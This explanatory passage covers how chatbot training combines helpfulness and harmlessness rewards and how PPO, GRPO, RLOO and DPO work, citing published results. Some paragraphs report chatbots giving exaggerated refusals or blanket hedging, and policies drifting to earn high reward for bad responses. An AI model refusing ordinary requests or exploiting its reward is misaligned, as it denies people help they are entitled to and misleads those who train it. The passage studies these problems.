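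A model trained only on helpfulness rankings or only on harmlessness rankings did much worse on the other kind than the 50% expected from guessing, so what it had learned was misleading there. For example, if someone asks how to rob a bank, the most helpful response is also the most harmful, and a model that always rewards helpfulness will pick it.

Training on both kinds of data fixed most of this, especially in larger models. When Bai and colleagues weighted the harmlessness data ten times as heavily, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 percent in their smallest model but only 1.5 percent in their largest, with 52 billion parameters. The conflict also seems to be unusual, since adding comparisons of summaries did not reduce the large models' accuracy on any of the tasks.

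Early versions of the chatbots gave the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Refusing is easy to learn and earns a high harmlessness score. The annotators had also only picked out the more harmful responses, so the data contained little about what makes an excellent answer to a harmful request. Training on more helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

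Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, found a similar conflict using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a reward model. AI judges scored the results:

| Training | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.7% | 50.0% |
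| Safety only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| Helpfulness only | 30.0% | 68.3% |
| Both together | 99.5% | 54.4% |

Training a chatbot on both safety and helpfulness improved both, so making it safer doesn't have to make it less helpful than it was. But most of the possible gain in helpfulness was lost, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the prompts. On prompts that only tested safety, over 30 percent of responses got the lowest helpfulness score, and sampling 64 responses instead of 16 didn't produce better ones. Rewriting prompts so that a good response had to be both safe and helpful raised the average result by 4.6 percent.

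*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports less encouraging results. Across its training runs, changes in safety and helpfulness were strongly negatively correlated (R² = 0.77), and no model became both safe and helpful, even when trained for both. The study used only four starting models, none near the state of the art, so stronger models may do better.

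### One overall ranking

The simplest way to combine criteria is to ask annotators which response is better overall and let them weigh the faults, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. This makes the annotators' job harder. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) compared overall preferences with separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators agreed with one another 61.7 percent of the time on overall preference, 69.0 percent on helpfulness and 66.5 percent on safety. In quality checks, the researchers approved at least 90 percent of the separate judgments but less than 80 percent of the overall ones.

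An overall score also hides which criteria produced it. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of existing reward models to find out what information those representations contained. With the small reward model RM-Gemma-2B, the classifier separated correct from incorrect responses 74.5 percent of the time, but harmful from harmless ones only 54.5 percent of the time. A developer who looked only at the final scores could miss this weakness.

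The priorities are hard to change later, too. InstructGPT's labelers prioritized helpfulness when ranking responses for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. With separate scores for each criterion, Ouyang and colleagues could have changed the balance without collecting new rankings.

### Adding scores with weights

The usual way to combine separate scores is a weighted sum:

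$$R(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(x,y)$$

where $r_k$ is the score for criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. Suppose the blender responses have the readability scores from the earlier reward model example. For accuracy and non-toxicity, each acceptable response scores 1 and the faulty one scores −2:

| Response | Accuracy | Non-toxicity | Readability | Total, equal weights | Total, readability weight 4 |
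|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, polite, clear) | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 3 | 6 |
| B (correct, legalistic) | 1 | 1 | −1.0 | 1 | −2 |
| C (wrong limit, very clear) | −2 | 1 | 2.0 | 1 | 7 |
| D (correct, insulting) | 1 | −2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

With equal weights, A wins easily, but C ties with B even though B is correct and C is not. If readability has weight $w$ and the other criteria keep a weight of 1, A's total is $2 + w$ and C's is $2w - 1$. C overtakes A once $w$ exceeds 3, and reinforcement learning would then push the chatbot toward friendly answers that give shoppers the wrong refund limit.

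Criteria with equal weights can still affect the total unequally. Bradley-Terry training produces wider gaps between scores when annotators choose more consistently, so a criterion they agree on can have more influence on the total. Multiplying all the readability scores by 4 would have the same effect as multiplying the weight of readability by 4.

For the chatbot Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues trained one model to estimate the probability that the chatbot had broken each of 23 rules, and averaged the results into a rule score. They put this score and a score for overall preference on a common scale and added them. Training on preferences alone made people like the responses more but also led the chatbot to break more rules. The final version, trained with the rule scores and with conversations designed to provoke violations, broke the rule in question in 8 percent of the conversations where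 people tried to make it do so.

An average can hide a single serious violation. If a response scores 0 on one of 23 rules because it certainly breaks that rule, and 1 on the other 22, its average is still about 0.96. Glaese and colleagues multiplied the rule scores instead when choosing the best of several finished responses, so that a 0 on any rule would make the combined score 0.

Separate scores also need enough data for each criterion. Training didn't help Sparrow follow its rules on insults, stereotypes, microaggressions, and medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suspect that this was partly because they had collected less data for those rules, to protect the annotators' well-being.

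Weights can have side effects on other criteria. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, scored parts of long answers separately. One reward model checked each clause for relevance, repetition and coherence, another checked each sentence for factual errors, and a third scored the whole answer for completeness. They then changed only the weight on relevance:

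| Weight on relevance | Clauses scored as relevant | Sentences scored as factual |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% |

Raising the relevance weight made the answers less accurate, even though the accuracy weight stayed the same. This is probably because the chatbot quoted less from its source passages. Quoting had kept its facts right but often added material the question hadn't asked for. Answers were about 46 percent longer at the lowest relevance weight than at the highest. The scores came from the reward models used in training, but a manual check of 30 examples found the same pattern in 24.

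Wu and colleagues also compared a chatbot trained with this method to one trained on overall preferences. Annotators preferred the first chatbot's answers in 30.5 percent of cases, the second's in 24.5 percent, and neither in the rest. Marking errors took them no longer than comparing whole answers, about six minutes per question.

### Normalizing each score separately

Adding scores too early can lose information. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, compares several responses to the same prompt. It turns each response's reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. The advantage determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the response.

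Suppose a chatbot writes two responses, and automatic checks give each one a point for a correct answer and another for the right format. If one response earns a single point and the other earns none, their advantages are 0.71 and −0.71. If the better response earns both points and the other still earns none, the advantages are the same, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the larger gap.

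Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, fixed this at Nvidia by normalizing each reward separately before adding them:

$$A_j = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{k,j} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

Here $r_{k,j}$ is response $j$'s score on criterion $k$, and the mean and standard deviation cover all responses to the prompt. The better response now gets 0.71 for passing one check and 1.41 for passing both. A final normalization across the training batch keeps the advantages from growing as developers add criteria.

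In a test of using software tools, this method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 30.2 percent with GRPO to 32.8 percent, and its rate of correct formatting from 76.3 to 80.7 percent. Results were mixed on some other tests, where GRPO was occasionally slightly better. Other work has adopted the method, including *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), which used it to train a model that searches for information. Liu and colleagues used automatic checks as rewards, so their results are only indirect evidence of how well the method works for criteria such as tone and readability.

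Weights still need to be chosen carefully after separate normalization. For the four blender responses, normalization would lower the readability weight at which C overtakes A from 3 to 2.5. The readability scores are less spread out than the accuracy scores, so putting both on the same scale makes readability count for more.

Changing a weight may also have little effect. Liu and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for solving mathematics problems and for keeping its answers under a length limit. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit, because keeping answers short was much easier than solving the problems. The model's behavior changed clearly only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

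### Requiring a minimum score

Another solution is a threshold, a minimum score on one criterion that a response must reach before its other scores count. Suppose the retailer gives a total of −10 to any blender response with an accuracy score below 0, and uses the weighted sum for the rest. Response C then gets −10 however readable it is, and response A ranks first at any positive readability weight.

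The penalty for failing the accuracy threshold has to be large enough to put C below B. If failing only canceled C's readability score, C would still get −1, which beats B's total of −2 when readability has a weight of 4. An accuracy threshold also doesn't penalize rudeness. At the same weight, the insulting D scores 1 and also beats B, so a retailer that won't tolerate insults needs a second threshold for non-toxicity.

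Liu and colleagues tried a threshold on the mathematics problems by giving the length reward only to correct answers. With their method, accuracy on AIME, a difficult competition test, rose from 53.1 to 57.7 percent. The share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 percent, which is acceptable if correctness matters more. After this change, adjusting the weight on length had more predictable effects.

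Meta trained two reward models for its Llama 2 chat models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because the conflict between these goals might make it harder for a single model to score both well (*Llama 2*, 2023). If Meta had tagged a prompt as risky, or the response's safety score was below a threshold of 0.15, the chatbot's reward was based only on the safety score. Otherwise it was based only on the helpfulness score.

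On Meta's test set, 89 percent of the responses that scored below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but 45 percent of the unsafe responses scored above it. A higher threshold would catch more unsafe responses but also reject more safe ones.

A reward with several levels can encourage quality above the minimum. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) gives −1 to an unsafe response, 1.25 to a safe one and 2.5 to one that is both safe and friendly. Friendliness can't make up for being unsafe, but the higher reward still encourages the chatbot to offer a legal alternative instead of a curt refusal.

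### Setting a limit on harm

A threshold applies to each response, while a constraint usually limits the average over many responses. In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues trained a reward model $r$ for helpfulness and a cost model $c$ for harm. Reinforcement learning then had to solve

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the chatbot's responses, and a higher $d$ makes the limit stricter. The limit needs a meaningful zero, which rankings alone can't provide. Annotators therefore also labeled each response safe or unsafe, and training pushed the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe ones below it.

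In practice, the chatbot trains on $r - \lambda c$, a weighted sum whose weight $\lambda$ changes during training. $\lambda$ rises when the average cost is over the limit, so that harm counts for more, and falls when the cost is under it, so that training can concentrate on helpfulness.

Dai and colleagues compared the adjustable weight with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved one criterion at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but still did worse than the adjustable weight, as judged by GPT-4. After three rounds of the full method, with new data each time, the share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53.1 to 2.5 percent. Human judges also found the chatbot more helpful than the original, a small 2023 model, Alpaca-7B.

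The weakness of a minimum average is that good responses can offset bad ones. If the retailer required an average accuracy score of at least 0, the chatbot could give response C, which scores −2, a third of the time, as long as its other responses scored 1. To limit C to 1 percent of responses, the retailer would have to require an average of at least 0.97.

Later methods make the limit more reliable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a final safety test on prompts kept out of training. The model is released only if a cautious estimate of its average cost is low enough. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, an earlier method that constrains the whole distribution of costs, not only the average. The paper's own method leaves the chatbot's parameters unchanged and adjusts the balance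 between reward and cost as the chatbot writes.

### Choosing levels at run time

All the training methods above build one balance between the criteria into the chatbot, whereas SteerLM (2023) lets people choose the balance each time they use the chatbot. *HelpSteer* (2023) applied SteerLM with ratings from 0 to 4 for five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A model trained on human ratings first predicts the attribute levels of many existing responses. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the chatbot to produce each response when given the prompt and those levels.

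A retailer could ask for low complexity when the chatbot answers shoppers and higher complexity when it answers the company's lawyers, without training another model. It would ask for high correctness in both cases, since it has no reason to let anyone lower it.

A chatbot may not produce the attribute levels it is asked for. Wang and colleagues noted in the HelpSteer2 paper that the original SteerLM training never checked whether the chatbot's own responses matched the requested levels. Their SteerLM 2.0 therefore samples several responses and trains the chatbot toward those that fit the request best. The original approach remains a useful comparison for newer methods, and *Steerable by Design* (2026) trained a model on prompts in the same style, which list attributes and levels before the question.

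### Who sets the weights

Developers make most of these choices. DeepMind's researchers wrote Sparrow's rules after reading earlier work on harms and consulting an in-house legal expert. They warned that the rules needed much more work before real use. Wu and colleagues chose weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factual accuracy and 0.3 for completeness.

Annotators also have some influence, especially when the instructions are loose. Bai and colleagues mostly let their annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and found that the annotators agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63 percent of the time. A developer who sets a precise weight on harmlessness may therefore still not know quite what the annotators counted as harmless.

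Weights are easier to choose from examples than by asking how important readability is in general. In the blender example, a retailer that wants A to rank above C has to keep readability's weight below 3. If it also wants the correct but legalistic B to rank above C, the weight has to be below 1. A company can collect such comparisons from the people responsible for its policies and check any proposed weights against them. If no weights satisfy all the comparisons, the company probably needs a threshold.

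## Changing the chatbot with reinforcement learning

Developers can use a reward model, or a weighted sum of several scores, to score any response the chatbot writes. They then use reinforcement learning to change the chatbot based on those scores, with prompts for which nobody has ranked responses.

### One training step

A single step goes roughly like this:

1. The training software draws a prompt from a large collection, such as the shopper's request to return the blender.
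2. The policy, which is the chatbot in its current state, writes one or more responses.
3. The reward model scores each response.
4. The software subtracts a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from its starting point.
5. It compares each result with an estimate of the reward to expect for that prompt. The difference is called the advantage.
6. It adjusts the policy's parameters to make responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

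The adjustment in the last step is a policy gradient:

$$\Delta\theta \propto A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

$\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $A$ for the advantage. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which changing the parameters raises the log-probability of response $y$ fastest. A large positive advantage moves the parameters far in that direction, and a negative one moves them the opposite way.

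Training could use the raw reward instead of the advantage, but the updates would be much noisier. If all four blender responses had positive scores, for example, any response sampled from the policy would become more probable, including the insulting one. Training would favor the better responses only over many samples. Subtracting the expected reward leaves the average update unchanged and, as Lambert explains, reduces the noise.

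Each update is small, so training repeats the step for thousands or even millions of batches. No human judges these new responses. Developers can read samples to check progress, but the training doesn't depend on this.

### The objective and the KL penalty

Over many steps, training tries to maximize

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

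$D$ is the collection of prompts, $x$ is a prompt from it, and $y$ is a response that the policy $\pi$ generates to that prompt. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over these prompts and responses, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the chatbot from before reinforcement learning, usually the version produced by supervised fine-tuning. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

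The logarithm compares how probable the response is now with how probable it was at the start. Its average over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Suppose response A, the correct and polite one, has a reward of 3 and is 20 tokens long. If training has made each token 1.5 times as probable as in the reference model, the whole response is about 3,300 times as probable. The logarithm of that ratio is $20 \times \ln 1.5 \approx 8.1$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the deduction is 0.81 and the reward falls to 2.19. With $\beta = 0.5$, the deduction is 4.05 and the reward falls to −1.05, so training would discourage such a large change. A response that has become less probable gets a small bonus, but the average penalty is never below zero.

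The penalty keeps the chatbot's responses close to the kind of text that the reward model was trained to score. A chatbot whose responses move further from that text can get high scores for bad responses, a problem covered in the next section.

The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy $\pi^*$ takes the starting probability of each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows with its reward. $Z(x)$ is the sum of these products over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting chatbot could write only the four blender responses, each a quarter of the time. With the equal-weight totals from the previous section as rewards, the solution would be:

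| Response | Reward | Starting probability | Best policy, β = 5 | Best policy, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, polite, clear) | 3 | 25% | 35.2% | 76.9% |
| B (correct, legalistic) | 1 | 25% | 23.6% | 10.4% |
| C (wrong limit, very clear) | 1 | 25% | 23.6% | 10.4% |
| D (correct, insulting) | −0.5 | 25% | 17.5% | 2.3% |

The weaker the penalty, the further the chatbot can move from its starting behavior toward giving only the response with the highest reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, it would write A almost every time.

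Developers can't use this formula directly for a real chatbot, because calculating $Z(x)$ would mean scoring every response the chatbot could write. Reinforcement learning instead moves toward the solution by sampling responses and adjusting their probabilities.

### PPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train InstructGPT, extends the basic policy gradient by estimating how well a response is going at each token and limiting how much any one batch of responses can change the policy.

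The estimates come from a value model, another large language model that trains alongside the policy. After each token, it predicts the reward that the finished response will get. Ouyang and colleagues started InstructGPT's value model as a copy of the reward model. If a token changes the prediction, that change gives a simple estimate of the token's advantage:

$$A_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

$V_t$ is the prediction before token $t$, $V_{t+1}$ is the prediction after it, and $r_t$ is any reward given at that token. The reward model's score is given only at the end of the response, so for most tokens $r_t$ is just the KL deduction. Most implementations combine these differences over several tokens.

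Response C shows why this is useful. It begins with an apology and then gives the shopper 60 days instead of 30. A good value model might predict a reward of 2.4 before the number "60" and 1.1 after it. If we ignore the KL deduction, that token has an advantage of −1.3, so training makes the wrong number less probable without penalizing the apology.

The limit on updates is necessary because writing responses is slow and developers want to use each batch more than once. They commonly take one to four update steps per batch. After the first, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. PPO therefore tracks the ratio between each token's current probability and its probability when the policy wrote it:

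$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

and maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest end of the range. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the policy wrote "30" with a probability of 50 percent. If the token has a positive advantage, the incentive to raise its probability during training on this batch ends at 60 percent. If the policy wrote "60" with a probability of 40 percent and the token has a negative advantage, the incentive to lower its probability ends at 32 percent.

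The minimum in the formula matters when a token's probability has moved the wrong way, perhaps because of updates for other responses. If a good token's probability has dropped from 50 to 35 percent, clipping doesn't apply and training can still raise it. Clipping limits the change from one batch, while the KL penalty discourages the total change since reinforcement learning began.

PPO takes a lot of computing resources because it needs four models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. A good value model is also hard to train, and Lambert says researchers haven't established the best way to do it.

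### GRPO

GRPO, the group-based algorithm from the previous section, does without the value model. DeepSeek introduced it for mathematical problems and later used it for R1. The group's average reward serves as the expected reward, so for response $i$ in a group of $G$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

The four blender totals have a mean of 1.125 and a standard deviation of about 1.24:

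| Response | Total | Difference from mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, polite, clear) | 3 | 1.875 | 1.51 |
| B (correct, legalistic) | 1 | −0.125 | −0.10 |
| C (wrong limit, very clear) | 1 | −0.125 | −0.10 |
| D (correct, insulting) | −0.5 | −1.625 | −1.31 |

(This standard deviation divides by the number of responses. Some software divides by one fewer, as in the two-response example in the previous section, which would make A's advantage 1.31.)

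Training makes A much more probable and D much less probable, and slightly discourages B and C. The equal weights gave the response with the wrong refund limit the same total as the one with the legal language, and reinforcement learning can't correct a poor choice of weights, so training discourages both equally.

A response's advantage also depends on the other responses in its group. If the policy had written only B, C and D, the mean would have been 0.5, and B and C would each have had an advantage of 0.71. Training would then have made the wrong refund limit more likely. GRPO usually needs more responses per prompt than PPO, partly so that the average is a fair baseline.

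The update uses the same clipping as PPO, but every token in a response gets the same advantage, so the apology in response C gets the same negative advantage as the number "60". The penalty on apologies tends to average out over many prompts, since apologies also appear in good responses. Standard GRPO also adds the KL penalty to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate small differences. Four responses with rewards of 1.01, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99 would get advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, about as large as those in the table. A reward model's scores are rarely precise enough for such small differences in reward to mean much. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division. But Lambert points out that when only one or two attempts at a hard problem succeed, this reduces the weight of those rare successes.

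REINFORCE Leave One Out (RLOO) is a similar method that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. Response A's advantage would be 3 minus the average of 1, 1 and −0.5, which comes to 2.5. B and C would each get −0.17, and D would get −2.17. These advantages are the differences from the mean in the table, multiplied by 4/3.

### Collecting fresh comparisons

As the chatbot improves, the old rankings become less useful. For example, once it has stopped insulting shoppers, a ranking that puts D below A no longer helps it improve. The reward model now has to compare two polite, accurate responses, and its training data may include few such pairs.

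This is why developers collect new rankings of the improved chatbot's responses. For example, some of InstructGPT's comparisons used responses from versions already trained with PPO. According to Lambert, data companies usually deliver comparisons in weekly batches, which lets developers replace the model that writes the responses during the project.

These comparisons are called on-policy data. In reinforcement learning, the term strictly means data from the latest version of the policy. For human comparisons, it also includes data from a recent version or a closely related chatbot, because a chatbot changes much faster than people can rank its responses.

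Lambert admits that the need for on-policy comparisons is not well documented. He cites research that found them particularly important compared with popular public datasets, which pool responses from many models. The repeated rounds of training for Llama 2 and early versions of Claude also suggest that developers found fresh data worth paying for. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't need on-policy data, because the model only has to imitate the example responses, whoever wrote them.

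### DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, uses the same human rankings as RLHF but without reinforcement learning. The chatbot doesn't write new responses during training, so DPO doesn't need a reward model to score them.

The method starts from the exact solution given earlier. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

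The troublesome $Z(x)$ is still there, but the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so they have the same $Z(x)$ and it cancels out. Putting the remaining terms into the Bradley-Terry loss, with the policy in training in place of the best one, gives the DPO loss for a pair:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

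As before, $y_w$ is the response the annotator preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. The formula is the reward model's loss, except that a response's score is now $\beta$ times the change in its log-probability since training began.

Suppose an annotator preferred A to C. Partway through training, A's log-probability has risen by 0.5 and C's has fallen by 0.5, so A is about 1.65 times as probable as it was and C about 0.61 times. The difference between the two changes is 1.0. Multiplying it by a $\beta$ of 0.1 gives A a lead of 0.1, which corresponds to a predicted 52.5 percent chance of winning and a loss of about 0.644. At the start of training, both changes were zero and the loss was 0.693. The difference would have to reach 10 for A's predicted chance of winning to be 73 percent.

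The loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two log-probabilities, so it would also be 0.644 if A's had fallen by 1 and C's by 2. The chatbot would then be less likely than before to write A, the preferred response. To prevent this, some developers add a supervised fine-tuning term for that response.

DPO is much simpler to run than PPO because it needs only the policy and the reference model. This simplicity helps explain why commercial tuning services use it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical survey, puts PPO's training cost at four to eight times that of DPO.

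### Comparing DPO with reinforcement learning

DPO and RLHF start from the same objective but train on different responses. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this difference as a trade-off. DPO learns from human judgments of a fixed set of responses, which the chatbot becomes less likely to write as it changes. RLHF trains on the chatbot's current responses, but it relies on a reward model that can misjudge them.

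They tested this on Anthropic's public comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. As DPO training went on, the chatbot got steadily better at predicting which of two existing responses people had preferred. The quality of its own responses, measured by how often they beat the starting model's, rose and then fell. With GRPO, quality kept rising along with the reward throughout the experiment. But early on, at the same small distance from the starting model, DPO won more often than GRPO. So DPO may be the better choice for a modest adjustment.

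The clearest evidence on why the methods differ comes from Meta. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chatbot on real user prompts. They gave every method the same reward model and varied how often DPO got new responses. In ordinary DPO, the starting chatbot writes all the responses in advance. In the online version, the current chatbot writes several at each step, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones become the preference pair. AI judges then compared the results on two sets of prompts:

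| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| DPO, responses written in advance | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, chatbot updated every 10 steps | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, chatbot updated every 5 steps | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, chatbot updated every step | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Using fresh responses made far more difference than the choice of formula. Online DPO beat GRPO on one test and lost to it on the other, and both did much better than ordinary DPO. Updating the response-writing chatbot only every five or ten steps still gave most of the gain, and it lets many computers write responses in parallel. The pattern was the same for mathematics problems with checkable answers, where accuracy was 53.7 percent for ordinary DPO, 58.7 for online DPO and 58.1 for GRPO.

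Online DPO is more complicated than the method described above because it needs a reward model and a chatbot that keeps writing responses. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also found that repeated rounds of DPO with new responses consistently beat a single round on fixed data. It reports that a separate preference model judged the new responses more accurately than the scores implied by a DPO-trained chatbot did, which is a good reason to keep a reward model.

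A Princeton project compared all three algorithms. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, used one reward model and about 7,500 prompts, and took DPO's pairs from the chatbot as it was before DPO began. These are the averages over seven tests of chat, creative writing, instruction following and knowledge:

| Starting model | After supervised fine-tuning | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
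|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.3 | 34.5 | 36.5 | 40.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.0 | 33.7 | 36.8 | 38.7 |

Despite its lead, GRPO scored lowest on IFEval, which tests exact instructions such as "do not use commas". A version based on the Llama chatbot scored 70.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 71.2 after DPO, but only 62.5 after PPO and 61.2 after GRPO. PPO and GRPO had most increased the qualities the reward model favored, and Bhaskar and colleagues attribute their low IFEval scores to that model, which had trouble detecting whether a response obeyed such instructions.

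Results from mathematics are less consistent. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen models of several sizes on school-level word problems, using pairs from the models' own attempts instead of human rankings. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 58.0 percent of the test problems after training with a version of GRPO, 54.4 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 49.1 percent after DPO. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 83.9 percent after DPO and 76.4 percent after supervised fine-tuning, but Li didn't test GRPO at that size. On harder mathematics and on general tests, the smaller model scored almost the same with each method.

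Li also compared plain DPO with 19 modified versions and found none significantly better. One of them, SimPO, was the worst method in the main comparison at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* recommends SimPO as the default for most developers, but Li's results suggest testing it first, particularly on a small model.

The choice of algorithm may matter less than the data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites an earlier comparison in which better preference data improved results by 8 percent, while switching from DPO to PPO improved them by 2.5 percent. A team with limited money would probably do better to improve its rankings before building a reinforcement learning system. If it can afford to generate and score new responses during training, the Meta results suggest doing so whether it uses DPO or PPO.

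### What the full process did for InstructGPT

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with the whole sequence, from example responses to PPO. Annotators preferred the responses of the 175-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3, a base model of the same size, 85 percent of the time. That figure fell to 71 percent when GPT-3 received a carefully chosen set of examples before each prompt, so some of the gain was available without further training.

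The chatbot also made up less information. For closed-domain tasks, such as summarizing a document, the response should contain only information from the prompt. Annotators found made-up information in 41 percent of GPT-3's responses to these tasks and in 21 percent of InstructGPT's.

How toxic InstructGPT's responses were depended on the instructions. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25 percent fewer toxic responses than GPT-3. Without that request the two were about equally toxic, and when asked for toxic text InstructGPT produced much more of it. It had become better at following instructions, good or bad, which fits with its training rankings having prioritized helpfulness. The model that had only been through supervised fine-tuning was the least toxic, but annotators also liked its responses least in this test, possibly because they were very short or broken.

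Ouyang and colleagues found no significant improvement on two tests of social bias, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs. These tests compare the probabilities a model gives to pairs of sentences, such as a stereotype and the same sentence about a different group. Asking InstructGPT to be respectful made its scores worse, apparently because it became more certain of its choices whether or not they followed a stereotype.

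Some faults probably came from the rankings themselves. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed several possibilities. In fact, the pumpkin would almost certainly be destroyed. Annotators had instructions to reward humility about uncertain facts, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned to favor hedging in general.

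Training on customers' prompts also made the model worse at some older tasks, including reading comprehension and translation from French to English. To reduce these losses, OpenAI mixed ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning by adding another term to the objective:

$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}} \big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

This term rewards the policy for predicting text from the original pretraining data, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. It reduced the drops in performance on every test and hardly changed how much annotators preferred the model's responses. The model even overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, which tests choosing sensible endings, but still trailed it on translation and two reading tests. Strengthening the KL penalty instead worked less well, because it lowered the reward considerably and never fully recovered the lost performance.

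The whole process took far less computing than pretraining. Training the largest InstructGPT model with PPO took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day.

### More recent results

Later chatbots start from a much higher level, so there is less room for improvement, but reinforcement learning on human preferences still makes a clear difference. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues took Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, and trained it further with RLOO. They chose RLOO because it had clearly beaten PPO and DPO in their earlier HelpSteer2 work. The rewards came from the model they had trained on their English comparisons:

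| Chatbot | MT Bench | Arena Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.29 | 62.4 | 52.5 |
| The same model after RLOO | 9.24 | 87.0 | 60.0 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 8.74 | 79.3 | 59.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 8.81 | 79.2 | 54.7 |

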